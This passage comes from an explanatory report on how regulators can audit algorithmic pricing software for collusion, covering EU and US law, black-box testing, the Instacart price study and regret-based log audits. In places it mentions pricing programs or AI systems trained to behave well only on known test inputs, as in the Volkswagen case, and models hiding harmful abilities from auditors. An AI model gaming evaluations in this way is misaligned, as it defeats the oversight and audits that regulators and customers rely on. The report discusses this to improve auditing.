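| Reviews a life insurance application using the applicant's age, health and habits | Yes |
| Predicts a group's yearly medical costs and adds expenses and profit to set the premium | Yes |
| Checks whether a health insurance claim is valid and how much to pay | No |
| Helps design life insurance products without assessing individuals | No |

The final boundary may differ, because guidelines still in draft in July 2026 will determine whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act, according to *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for European actuaries.

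The rules that the code would help to check do not apply yet either. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply to this group of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, while most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the delay covers the sections containing the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 74 is in a different chapter, so the power to demand code may already be in force. A supervisor could hardly use it before December 2027, because there would be no binding requirements to check the code against.

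Those requirements don't cover collusion either. An authority that found signs of it while checking an insurer's program could not pursue them under the AI Act. It would have to include them in a yearly report to the competition authorities, which have their own powers to investigate.

The final text of the same amendments, published by the Council of the EU (2026), puts the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office can demand source code under the same two conditions as national supervisors. It can also inspect premises, order companies to give access to their AI systems and explain them, and fine those that refuse. These broader powers might extend to a system's weights.

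The Office may appoint outside experts and auditors, which helps with the shortage of staff but means secrets could leak through those experts, as described earlier. Information the Office collects may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, and a company that asks to see the evidence against it does not automatically see other companies' business secrets. The text contains no bar on the experts' later work, so the Office would have to put one in their contracts.

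Another European law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, determines which platforms count as very large. It also lets the Commission order such a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them, without first exhausting other options. This power is meant for checking that the platform meets its duties under the Act, such as dealing with illegal content and other risks to society. The Commission could use it to learn how a marketplace ranks sellers' offers, but the power was not designed to detect collusion through the sellers' own programs.

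### Trade agreements

Giancarlo also raised a diplomatic objection to the CFTC's plan. The American government had opposed Chinese attempts to obtain American technology companies' source code, and would find it harder to object if its own agencies did the same. Trade negotiators have tried to treat the two cases differently. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 forbade each government to demand source code as a condition for importing, selling or using software from the other two countries. But it let regulators and courts require code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, as long as they protected it against unauthorised disclosure.

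Under a clause like this, a competition authority could demand the code of a foreign supplier it was investigating. A law requiring every supplier to deposit its code with the government before selling software would be much harder to defend. A regular inspection programme falls between these two cases, and the government would have to argue that each visit was a specific inspection and not a condition of sale.

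### When rivals can read each other's code

A leaked pricing program may harm customers rather than the seller, who is ordinarily the one harmed when a secret gets out. Salcedo (2015) argued in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* that collusion becomes easier when firms can read each other's pricing programs.

Harrington's two-firm market shows why. Suppose firm A's program copies whatever price firm B last charged, and both prices are currently low. B can see A's low price but not the reason for it. As far as B knows, A simply wants to compete, in which case B would lose money by raising its price.

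Suppose B obtains A's code and learns that if B charges the high price once, A will raise its price in the next period. B would earn 1 instead of 2 in the first period, then 4 instead of 2 in every later period. Raising its price is profitable if B values a unit of profit next period at more than a third of a unit this period. Both firms then end up charging the high price without either sending the other a message.

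B could have discovered A's pricing rule by experimenting, but experiments cost money and their results are hard to interpret when costs and demand keep changing. Reading the code removes that doubt. The code is also more convincing than a promise from A, because A's program will follow it until someone changes it.

An authority can usually count on a company to guard its own secrets and complain about weak protection. But two sellers who would both profit from higher prices have less reason to complain if each learns about the other's pricing program. An expert who inspects both programs, or a supplier that serves both sellers, might pass this information between them without either seller objecting. The authority therefore has to protect the code even when its owner seems unconcerned.

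The argument is strongest against publishing pricing code, which some people might favour so that researchers and customers could check it, and much weaker against confidential inspection. It also depends on what the code contains. Publication would make collusion easiest when the code is most readable, whereas a rival who saw a neural network's source code without its weights would learn almost nothing about how the network responds to a price cut.

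### Are the secrets as valuable as companies claim?

Companies have good reasons to exaggerate their claims of secrecy. Such claims are easy to make and hard for outsiders to check, and they may keep an investigator away from something embarrassing. The pesticide dispute shows how far such claims can go. The EPA believed the law protected only a narrow range of information, mainly formulas and manufacturing processes. Pesticide companies won several court rulings that "trade secrets" could also include health and safety data. As a result, the EPA could not disclose much of the evidence on which it had approved the products.

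Congress then changed the law in 1978 to allow disclosure, and the Supreme Court noted that Monsanto continued to submit data and expand its research afterwards. If disclosure had made the research worthless, Monsanto would presumably have cut back. But the new law also gave companies ten years of exclusive use of data on new active ingredients, and it kept most manufacturing details secret. Monsanto's behaviour is evidence that a company can tolerate partial disclosure when the law protects the most valuable part, not that its secrets had no value.

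Pricing software probably contains a similar mixture. Much of the code does routine work such as loading data, and many learning methods are public. The weights, the demand estimates and the seller's costs are more sensitive, because a competitor could use them immediately. Trading firms have a stronger case for secrecy than most shops, since someone who knows how a trading program will react can profit within seconds, while a shop's rival can at best adjust its own prices or copy a method.

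An authority can test a claim of secrecy by asking the company to mark the files it considers secret and explain how a competitor would benefit from each. It can then put the marked files in the locked room and treat the rest as ordinary evidence. A company that marks every file should have to give this explanation even for routine code, such as the code that loads a spreadsheet.

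## Testing what the program does

Most questions about a pricing program concern the prices it sets, which an auditor can learn by running the program without reading its code. The seller can keep the program on its own computers and send back only the prices, so testing exposes fewer secrets than inspecting the code. Testing also works the same way whether the program is a one-line repricing rule or a neural network.

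### Running the program on chosen inputs

Harrington suggests testing whether a program punishes price cuts by varying only the rivals' prices and repeating this for a representative sample of cost and demand conditions.

Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for an item and have both charged $20 for a week. Every day 100 customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The auditor runs one seller's program and sets the other seller's price, cutting it to $17 for one day and then returning it to $20. The table shows how two invented programs respond.

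| Day | Rival's price, chosen by the auditor | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17 | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | $20 | $17 | $14 |
| 3 | $20 | $20 | $14 |
| 4 | $20 | $20 | $14 |
| 5 | $20 | $20 | $17 |
| 6 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

If the auditor leaves the rival's price at $20 throughout, both programs stay at $20, so the rival's price cut must have caused the changes. Program A copies the rival's price from the day before. Program B drops below the rival's reduced price and stays there for three days, although the rival has already gone back to $20.

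The auditor can also calculate how much the cut would cost a real rival. On day 1 the rival would serve all 100 customers and earn $700 instead of $500. It would then sell nothing on days when the program was cheaper, losing $500 on one such day against program A and $2,000 on four against program B. Overall, the cut would cost the rival $300 against A and $1,800 against B.

Both programs therefore make undercutting unprofitable, though A's seller may only be keeping a promise to match competitors. The test measures the programs' responses exactly, but the authority still needs a rule about which responses to forbid. Program B's seller might argue that the program responded to a day without sales as if demand had slumped. To check this, the auditor can run the program again with the rival at $20 and no customers on day 1. If the price stays at $20, the program was reacting to the rival.

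To hold demand fixed when changing a rival's price, the auditor has to keep the same customers and calculate how many of them would switch. Leaving the seller's sales figure unchanged would create a situation that could never occur, because a rival's price cut reduces the seller's sales. A program that uses only the seller's sales data would not react to the cut and would pass the test. Calculating how many customers would switch requires an estimate of demand, which opposing experts can dispute.

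### Too many inputs

Desai and Kroll, whose 2018 work on testing software Harrington draws on, pointed out that a program may accept too many different inputs for anyone to try them all. If a pricing program has 20 input variables and the auditor tries each at only 10 levels, there are 10 to the power of 20 combinations. At a million runs a second, testing them all would take about three million years.

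Harrington answers that testing for one kind of behaviour may require only a small part of these combinations. An auditor could choose 50 combinations of cost and demand and try 11 rival prices in each, ranging from no cut to a very deep one, for a total of 550 runs. If each run lasts 14 simulated days, the program sets 7,700 prices, which takes a small network less than a second.

Programmers routinely limit their tests in this way. MIT's *Reading 2* (2025), a text for a course on building software, teaches students to divide a function's possible inputs into groups and choose good test cases. But the groups may leave something out. A program might start a price war only after both sellers have charged high prices for a month, and an auditor whose 50 conditions include no such month would miss it.

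Choosing the conditions at random makes it possible to calculate this risk. If a program punishes price cuts in a share p of all market conditions, the chance that n random conditions all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testing can show that a program has faults but never that it has none, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970. If a program punishes in 1% of conditions, 50 tests will miss the punishment about 61% of the time, and 300 tests will miss it about 5% of the time. If it punishes in one condition in a million, 300 tests will almost certainly miss it.

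This limit matters less for collusion than for aircraft control software, where a single rare fault can kill people. A threat that applies in one market condition in a million cannot keep prices high, because rivals would profit from undercutting in all the others. But the auditor has to test the program under actual market conditions. If both sellers have charged high prices for the past year, a program that punishes undercutting only after a month of high prices would punish it on any day. Test conditions taken from the seller's own records are therefore better than ones the auditor makes up.

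### A program that keeps changing

The other difficulty Desai and Kroll raise is that a program may have changed since it set the suspicious prices. Harrington replies that a program can keep adjusting its prices while the features that matter for collusion stay fairly stable. If the seller has saved old copies, the auditor can easily check whether this holds for a particular program. The auditor can run the same 550 tests on a copy from each month of the year and see when the punishments began. Otherwise, the auditor can test only the current version.

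Testing can change a program that is still learning, because it will adjust to invented prices as it would to real ones. The auditor should therefore start each run with a fresh copy of the program and switch the learning off. This reveals the rule the program follows now. To find out how that rule will change, the auditor needs much longer runs with the learning on, and the result will depend on which program is used as the rival.

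A language model may also give different prices for the same prompt, so comparing one run with a price cut to one without proves little. The auditor has to repeat both many times and compare the averages.

According to Harrington, a well-defined test also lets managers find out whether they are complying with the law. A seller could have its program test itself at regular intervals. But a seller that knows the exact test inputs can also train its program to behave well only on those inputs. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. An authority can reduce this risk by publishing the behaviour it forbids and keeping its test cases secret.

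### Testing from outside

All of this requires access to the program or a seller willing to run it. An authority usually has neither before it opens an investigation, and journalists and consumer groups never do. All of them can test the live service instead, and the OECD describes several ways to do so.

One way to test what a pricing program does is scraping, in which software loads a seller's web pages and records the prices. A scraper that visits two booksellers every hour collects 8,760 prices from each in a year, enough to measure how often and how quickly one follows the other's price changes. It does not record their costs, so it cannot distinguish a price war from a fall in the wholesale price. It also records only the price that the site shows to a scraper, and a small change in the page's layout can stop it working.

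Someone scraping prices has to wait for a seller to cut one. A seller who suspects its competitors could instead cut its own price on randomly chosen days and record how they respond. Costs are unlikely to drop on only those days, so if competitors react consistently, the cuts are probably the cause. The experiment would cost the seller some profit, and it wouldn't show why competitors react as they do.

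Auditors can look for personalised prices by simulating users. They create accounts that differ in one respect, such as the home address, and compare the prices offered to each. If the prices consistently differ, the address probably affects them. But these accounts lack a long purchase history, so a site may treat them all as new customers and charge them the same. The OECD calls simulated users at best a proxy for real ones.

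Volunteers bring their real histories, so they see what customers see. But an auditor can't change a volunteer's income while holding everything else constant, and people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Outside testers may also face legal trouble if, for example, a site's terms forbid scraping or fake accounts. Consumer Reports' *New Paper* introduces a study of the legal barriers to such audits.

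### What 193 shoppers found on Instacart

In 2022 the grocery delivery company Instacart bought Eversight, whose software lets retailers experiment with prices on shoppers. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint study with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union, examined whether different shoppers were getting different prices for the same groceries.

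The researchers ran five tests in September 2025, three at Safeway stores and two at Target stores. Volunteers joined a video call or, in one test, met in a conference room. In each test, they selected the same store and put the same 18 to 20 products in their online baskets at the same time. They chose in-store pickup or gave the store's own address, so that delivery to different homes could not affect the prices. They bought nothing, but sent in screenshots and answered questions about themselves. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 supplied complete and correct files.

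Instacart showed 74% of the products at more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps were 23%. A box of Wheat Thins crackers at a Safeway in Seattle had four prices:

| Price | Share of volunteers |
|---|---|
| $3.99 | 8% |
| $4.31 | 8% |
| $4.69 | 22% |
| $4.89 | 62% |

The totals for a whole basket varied by about 7% on average. The researchers convert this into roughly $1,200 a year for a household of four, 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a household spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it always got a high total.

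The evidence that prices differed is strong. The volunteers all checked prices at the same store at the same moment, so neither a change in costs nor a sale that had just ended can explain the gaps. The volunteers also fell into groups that saw identical prices for every product. At the Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly all of them fell into seven such groups, as one would expect if software sorts shoppers into groups for an experiment.

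It is less clear how the software decided which shoppers saw which price. Instacart said that it assigned shoppers at random and used no personal or demographic data in these experiments, although makers of packaged goods might use behavioural data to decide on discounts. The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart. This fits the company's account, but the volunteers were not a representative sample, and 193 people are too few to reveal small differences. Gardner and Gedye (2026) call the tests controlled experiments in *Same Cart Different Price*, their presentation of the study to a United Nations working group. The researchers controlled the store, the time and the products, but they could not control who saw which price.

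Instacart's source code would help an auditor a great deal. The auditor could read the few lines that assign each shopper to a group and see whether they use a random number or a postcode.

An auditor would have to inspect the right company's code. Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it scraped Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been evaluating how large to make that charge. An auditor who read all of Target's pricing software would not have found the experiment.

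Instacart has since stopped offering the technology that let retailers charge different shoppers different prices, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Screenshots and publicity ended the practice without a court order or access to the program. In January 2026 California's attorney general announced an investigation into the use of personal data to set individual prices. Mondaq's *Amidst Uncertainty From FTC, States Zero In on Dynamic and Algorithmic Pricing* describes the investigation as part of the attention that the study attracted.

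### Making the company supply the evidence

An authority with legal powers can collect far more data than volunteers can. The European Commission's Google Shopping case involved 1.7 billion search results, which filled 5.2 terabytes. The Commission wanted to know whether Google displayed its own price comparison service more prominently than competing ones, and investigators can check that directly from a large enough collection of results pages.

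The 1.7 billion records of search results could not show how much a low position hurts a competitor, because they covered only what happened. Finding out what would have happened under a different ranking takes an experiment. To assess the harm, the Commission relied partly on experiments and surveys about how visibility affects clicks, and it sent questionnaires to several hundred companies.

Large digital companies routinely run such experiments, showing different versions of a page to randomly chosen users and comparing what they do. The OECD suggests that authorities ask for the results of old experiments or have the company help with a new one. Instacart's old results would be valuable because its own records of a price experiment should contain each shopper's group, the prices shown and the resulting sales, for far more than 193 people.

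In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority order a company to carry out a specified test or demonstration. The authority can also make the company vary its usual conduct towards some users to generate the information. The power applies only to the largest digital companies, so it could reach a dominant marketplace but not an ordinary bookseller. Such a test combines the strengths of the other methods because it uses real customers and the authority chooses what varies. The company still runs the test, so the authority needs a way to check that it did so honestly.

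The US Federal Trade Commission has started with written questions. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows it to demand information for a broad study without a specific law enforcement purpose. It used this power on 28 October 2026 to issue its orders on personalised pricing (FTC, 2026). *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) names the nine companies: Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. The FTC is asking about personal data, about other factors such as loyalty programmes, and about how ride and delivery companies calculate workers' pay. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond, so the first answers are due around the middle of December.

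Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, also reports that the FTC has asked for the "inputs, tools and procedures" behind prices and pay. Neither Smalley nor James mentions source code, although the full orders may contain more detailed demands.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, sent in 2024 to companies that supply pricing tools, gives some idea of what such demands look like. It asked the companies to describe each tool, including the type of model, and to list every data field the tool used. They also had to submit technical documents, such as system diagrams and testing procedures, and any studies of how the tool affected prices and sales. None of the questions asked for source code. An official at each company had to swear to the answers.

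Written questions cost an authority much less than reading nine companies' code, but the answers are the companies' own accounts. Outside tests can check parts of those accounts. If a company swears that home addresses play no role in its prices, tests using simulated users with different addresses may show that they do.

Such tests would become more useful under a policy that the FTC proposed in August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026) explains that a business might break the law if it set a personalised price without clearly disclosing that it had done so, why, and with what data. The proposal concerns sales where customers reasonably expect personal data not to affect the price. A tester would then have to show, which screenshots could do, that the price changed with the data and that no explanation appeared.

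### The case for looking inside as well

In 2021 Google lobbied the European Union over its draft AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated and argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a compatible position, treating black-box access as the minimum because it at least provides concrete evidence about the particular system. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms professionally, disagrees with Casper and colleagues and answers them point by point in *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024).

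Casper and colleagues point out that a system can have so many possible inputs that auditors who see only inputs and outputs have to guess which ones matter, and may miss rare failures. With the weights, software can calculate which small change to the inputs would alter the output most, and so search directly for the worst case. This advantage is modest for a pricing network with 20 inputs, because an outsider can get roughly the same information by running the program once, then 20 more times with a different input changed slightly each time. Very small changes may not affect the price, however. A language model that reads a page of text has far more possible inputs, so access to its weights helps more.

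O'Neil replies that guessing is unnecessary, because an auditor can use all the available historical data to see how the system treated actual people. This works well for detecting discrimination but not collusion. If every seller expects any price cut to start a price war, nobody cuts prices, and the data show steady, high prices but not the threat that sustains them. The auditor therefore has to test how the program responds to a hypothetical price cut.

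Casper and colleagues also object that black-box tests don't let an auditor examine a system's parts separately. O'Neil agrees but sees no flaw in this, since auditors should determine whether something is going wrong, not where. In the Trivago case, knowing that something was wrong was nearly enough, because the advertisements were misleading whatever caused the ranking. Casper and colleagues have the better argument in a cartel case, because the same high price could come from a manager's override, a supplier that pools confidential data or a rule that the program learned by itself, and the law treats these very differently.

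Their complaint that black-box tests give little help in repairing a system matters less for pricing algorithms, because a competition authority can order a seller to stop punishing rivals' price cuts and leave the engineering to the seller. Their recommendation to retrain a model slightly, to bring out harmful abilities it normally hides, is useful if the worry is dangerous knowledge, but an authority mostly cares about the program that is setting prices now.

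The case Casper and colleagues make for "outside-the-box" information, such as code and documentation, applies almost unchanged to pricing. An auditor who sees in the code that a program stores the last 30 days of prices knows that a 14-day test is too short. An auditor who finds a filter, as the experts did at Trivago, knows to record what it removes. A company can give this kind of access without handing over the model's weights. In one arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model and the company then runs them on the real one.

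Their most serious objection for pricing is that a developer who knows about a test can adjust the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying problem. O'Neil accepts a system that consistently passes a good set of tests, however it reaches its answers. That is reasonable when the tests use real decisions about real customers, but much riskier when a seller hands over a copy of its program and nobody knows whether that copy sets the prices.

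An auditor can check the copy by feeding it situations from the seller's records and comparing its prices with those that customers were charged. If the copy reproduces every price in 1,000 situations picked at random, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would give the right price in at least 99.7% of the recorded situations. Including the original dates and times also leaves the program little information it could use to detect a test. The check works only if the records have not been falsified. If the program sets some prices at random, the auditor also needs the probabilities from which each price was drawn, because the same inputs will not always produce the same price.

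## Auditing the seller's logs with a statistical test

An auditor can apply a statistical test to the log of prices a pricing program set while it was in use, as Hartline and colleagues proposed in 2024. Like running a copy of the program under chosen conditions, this works for any kind of pricing software, and the seller doesn't have to hand over code or weights.

For each round of pricing, the log, or transcript, records the probability that the program would post each possible price, the price it drew, and how much the seller then sold. A round might be a day, a minute or a single customer.

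### Measuring missed profit

Colluding sellers pass up the extra profit that each could earn today by undercutting the others, whereas a competing seller takes it. The audit therefore measures calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned by systematically replacing each price it used with the best alternative, while its rivals' prices stayed as they were:

regret = the largest value, over all replacement rules σ, of the average of [(σ(p) − c) × x(σ(p)) − (p − c) × x(p)]

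Here p is the seller's price, c is its cost per unit, and x(p) is the quantity it would sell at price p in that round. A replacement rule σ might be "charge $18 whenever you charged $20, and keep all other prices the same". The last product is the profit from the seller's own price, and the product before it is the profit from the replacement price. The average covers all rounds and, within each round, all the prices the program might have drawn. The auditor finds the best rule one price at a time, by looking for the replacement that would have earned the most in the rounds where the program used that price, and then adds up the gains.

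Suppose two shops each pay $10 for an item, match each other at $20 and split 100 customers a day. Each earns $500. At $19, either shop would have served all 100 customers and earned $900, so each has a regret of $400 a day. Both shops fail the audit because they passed up this extra profit, and the auditor doesn't have to decide whether their matching rule is collusive.

Prices that move together are not a problem by themselves. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then. A hotel that charges $150 on weekdays and $100 at weekends has no regret if each price was the best one for the days the hotel charged it.

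Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give another reason to tolerate such patterns. They prove that in some games a broad class of learning programs cannot reach low calibrated regret without gaining useful information from how the others play. A ban on all implicit exchange of information between programs could therefore prohibit programs that compete well. They constructed these games as worst cases, so the proof doesn't establish how often this happens in real markets.

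### A market with two sellers

Hartline and colleagues illustrate their 2024 audit with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. One buyer arrives in each round, and the most they would pay for each product is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the product whose price is further below the most they would pay for it, or buys nothing if both prices are too high.

The sellers charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they compete. If they collude, they charge about 0.60 and 0.66 and earn more in total. The paper gives these prices but not the regret, so the figures below are a separate calculation based on its assumptions.

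When seller 2 charges 0.66 and seller 1 charges any price p up to 0.66, the chance that the buyer chooses seller 1 is (1 − 0.66²)/2 + 0.66 − p, or about 0.942 − p. Seller 1's profit per round is this chance times its margin, p − 0.1:

| Seller 1's price | Chance of a sale | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.342 | 0.171 |
| 0.56 | 0.382 | 0.176 |
| 0.52 | 0.422 | 0.177 |
| 0.48 | 0.462 | 0.176 |

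Seller 1's best price is 0.52, so its regret at 0.60 is about 0.006 per round, less than 4% of its profit. Seller 2's regret is about 0.009, because it could earn more by cutting its price from 0.66 to 0.56.

The regret is small compared with the harm to buyers. The share of buyers who find both products too expensive and leave with nothing rises from 27.5% under competition to 39.6% under collusion. An authority can't use regret to estimate how much a cartel harms its customers, and it needs a precise test to detect a regret this small.

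### When the auditor does not know the cost

The calculation depends on seller 1's cost, which the auditor may not know. A seller with a higher cost has less reason to cut its price. The table shows seller 1's regret under different assumptions about its cost when it charges 0.60 and seller 2 again charges 0.66.

| Assumed cost | Best price | Regret at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true cost) | 0.52 | 0.0062 |
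| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.0029 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.0008 |
| 0.258 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.0004 |

Hartline and colleagues give the seller the benefit of the doubt. The auditor sets a range of plausible costs, calculates the regret for every cost in the range, and uses the lowest:

plausible regret = the minimum, over all costs c in the range, of the calibrated regret at c

If the auditor knows that seller 1's cost is at most 0.15, the seller's plausible regret is 0.0029. If the range of possible costs extends to 0.258 or beyond, the plausible regret is zero, and the test cannot distinguish a colluding seller from an honest one whose costs are more than two and a half times as high.

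Hartline and colleagues accept this weakness because courts cannot know what sellers are thinking in ordinary cartel cases either. A seller that behaves as if its costs were higher than they are can escape the audit, just as it might have escaped an investigation before pricing software existed.

### Estimating sales at other prices

So far the calculation has assumed that the auditor knows how much the seller would have sold at any price. A real log contains only the sales at the price the program posted. The audit fills this gap by using the program's own random variation in price. For each round, the estimated demand at price p is:

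- the observed demand divided by the probability of posting p, if the program posted p
- zero, if it posted any other price

Each estimate is far from the truth, but the average is correct in the long run because sales at a rarely posted price count for more. If a program posts $18 with probability one in ten, each sale at $18 counts ten times, to make up for the nine rounds in ten when the program posted another price.

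An ordinary average of the logged sales at a given price could be badly wrong. Suppose a shop has 100 busy days and 100 quiet days. At $18 it would sell 60 items on a busy day and 20 on a quiet one, an average of 40. Its program posts $18 with a probability of 50% on busy days and 10% on quiet days, so the log contains about 50 busy days and 10 quiet days at that price. The ordinary average over those 60 days is about 53 items, far above the true 40. The audit instead divides each day's sales by the probability of posting $18 that day, so each busy day counts as 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 items and each quiet day as 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200. The total is 8,000, and dividing by all 200 days gives the correct average of 40.

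The weighting also stops a seller from making low prices look unprofitable by trying them mostly when nobody is shopping. But it works only if every price has some chance of appearing in every round, because a program that always charges the same price under the same conditions produces no evidence about other prices.

Hartline and colleagues suggest adding a little randomness to such programs. In a small share of rounds, the program draws a price from the whole list, with every price equally likely, and in the rest it works as before. With ten prices, doing this in 1% of rounds gives each price a probability of at least one in a thousand. If prices run from 0 to 1, it adds at most 0.01 to the seller's average regret.

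### How much data the test needs

The regulator chooses a target regret, r. The auditor estimates the plausible regret from the log and adds an error margin, which is larger when the log is short or some prices had very low probabilities. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r. A seller whose program hardly experimented fails even if it priced perfectly, because it has not supplied enough evidence.

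The paper proves that the test is reliable when the number of rounds is at least:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/a) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²

In this formula, k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest of them, m is the lowest probability the program ever gives any price, and a is the accepted chance of error. With this much data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − a, and one whose plausible regret is 2r or more fails with at least the same probability. There is no guarantee for sellers in between.

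With ten prices up to 1, a target of 0.01, a 5% chance of error and a lowest probability of one in a thousand, the formula gives about 17 trillion rounds, which would take more than 500,000 years at one price per second. Raising the lowest probability to one in a hundred cuts this to about 170 billion rounds, but the program then has to pick its price at random in a tenth of rounds. The test would still not catch seller 1 in the example, whose regret of 0.006 is below the target. Halving the target would quadruple the number of rounds.

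The formula gives a number of rounds that is always enough, but an estimate may be accurate much sooner. A bookseller that sells a title twice a week would need longer than a lifetime to pass. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 refinement that the requirement is large, and consider the audit better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

If regulators made passing the test compulsory, most small sellers would break the law for lack of data. Hartline and colleagues also mention safe harbours in their 2026 paper, which would protect sellers whose programs pass. Under a safe harbour, a small seller that could not pass would only miss out on that protection.

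### Prices the program never posts

The 2025 refinement no longer requires a program to give every price some probability, since sellers may want to avoid certain prices. A seller may prefer $2.99 to $3.00, for example. For a price that the program could not have posted in a given round, the auditor assumes the highest demand consistent with the rest of the log. Since raising a price doesn't increase sales, demand at $3.00 is at most the demand at the next lower price the program might have posted. If there is no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought. The regret calculated under these assumptions is called pessimistic regret.

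A price the seller never charged adds little to its pessimistic regret when a nearby price is in the log. If a shop pays $2.00 per item and sells 100 at $2.99, its profit is $99. The auditor assumes that the shop would also have sold 100 at $3.00, for a profit of $100, so the pessimistic regret from never charging $3.00 is $1.

Larger gaps in the prices tried are more damaging. Suppose a shop buys an item for $10, sells 50 a day at $20 and never tries $22. The auditor assumes it would also have sold 50 a day at $22, and calculates a regret of $100 a day. The shop may know from experience that its customers would leave at that price, but it has to charge $22 occasionally to prove it.

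Hartline and colleagues show that no audit can do much better. If two markets differ only in demand at prices the program never posts, they produce identical logs, so an auditor who wants to avoid passing guilty sellers has to assume the worse of the two.

The refinement also helps when a seller recorded its prices but not the probabilities. If the program changes slowly, the auditor can count how often each price appeared over a period and use these frequencies instead. Nobody has yet designed a test that confirms from the log alone that a program changes slowly enough.

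### Why a simpler comparison fails

A more common measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with the most it could have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Many learning programs keep this regret low, and auditing it would be simpler. But a colluding seller can pass such an audit if it knows something about its customers.

In an example Hartline and colleagues gave in 2024, seller 1 in the two-seller market can recognise buyers who would pay at most 0.5 for either product. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while seller 2 always charges 0.66. By the same calculation as before, seller 1 earns about 0.020 per round from the first group and 0.158 from the rest, or 0.178 in total. The best single price would have earned 0.177, so seller 1 has no regret by this measure. But if it had kept the 0.30 price and charged everyone else 0.52, it would have earned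 0.177 from them instead of 0.158. Its calibrated regret is therefore about 0.019, three times as high as in the earlier example.

The 2025 paper shows that the simpler measure can fail even when neither seller has private information. Many learning programs almost always post whichever price would have earned the most in total so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that these totals become outdated when a rival changes its behaviour, and the rival can exploit the delay. In the market Hartline and colleagues constructed, a rival gets such a program to post high prices in a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could under competition, and both have almost no best-in-hindsight regret.

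This can't happen if both sellers keep their calibrated regret low. If only one does, a rival may still be able to lead it to high prices, but the rival then fails its own audit. An authority that uses the test should therefore audit every important seller in a market.

### Programs that look as if they had higher costs

A seller might deliberately enter a false cost into its software. Hartline and colleagues tested whether a program given the true cost could also produce prices that would look competitive if the cost were higher. They simulated the same two-seller market with 19 possible prices, from 0.05 to 0.95. Both sellers used a version of Q-learning that remembers no past prices and experiments in 1% of rounds. The team ran the simulation 100 times, with a million rounds in each run.

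The programs usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, although the competitive prices are 0.50 and 0.55. They had no memory of past prices, so they could not punish a price cut as the programs of Calvano and colleagues did. The prices were high because the programs wrongly estimated what each price would earn. The audit does not distinguish such errors from deliberate restraint, which helps buyers, because they pay too much in both cases.

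Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible. More data would not have solved this problem, because the pattern was similar when the researchers used the exact demand.

The simulations also show that the guarantee is far from practical use. They compare the estimates with the threshold but leave out the error margin. If the programs spread their experiments evenly over the 19 prices, the margin at 95% confidence is about 150 after a million rounds, while the highest possible price is 0.95, so no seller could have passed the full test. An authority could still use the estimates to decide whom to investigate, but without the promised error rates.

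Hartline and colleagues recommend combining the audit with an investigation of costs. Failing the test would be illegal in itself, with no need to prove harm to buyers, but the authority would first have to work out which costs are reasonable in the industry. For a retailer, invoices from wholesalers may be enough. Costs are harder to establish for a hotel or an airline, where one more guest or passenger costs little and most expenses are shared among customers. Companies that supply pricing software could also be required to log the cost each customer enters.

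### What a clean log does not prove

Passing the audit clears the seller only for the period in the log. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that secretly flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the competitive program runs, the seller passes, even if the auditor learns about the coin. They defend this by arguing that the law should judge outcomes, and they prove that no audit of the log alone can reliably measure the regret of the whole arrangement, including the coin flip. For customers who have already paid, what matters is the prices they were charged. But the seller could flip the coin again tomorrow, so it has to keep passing audits.

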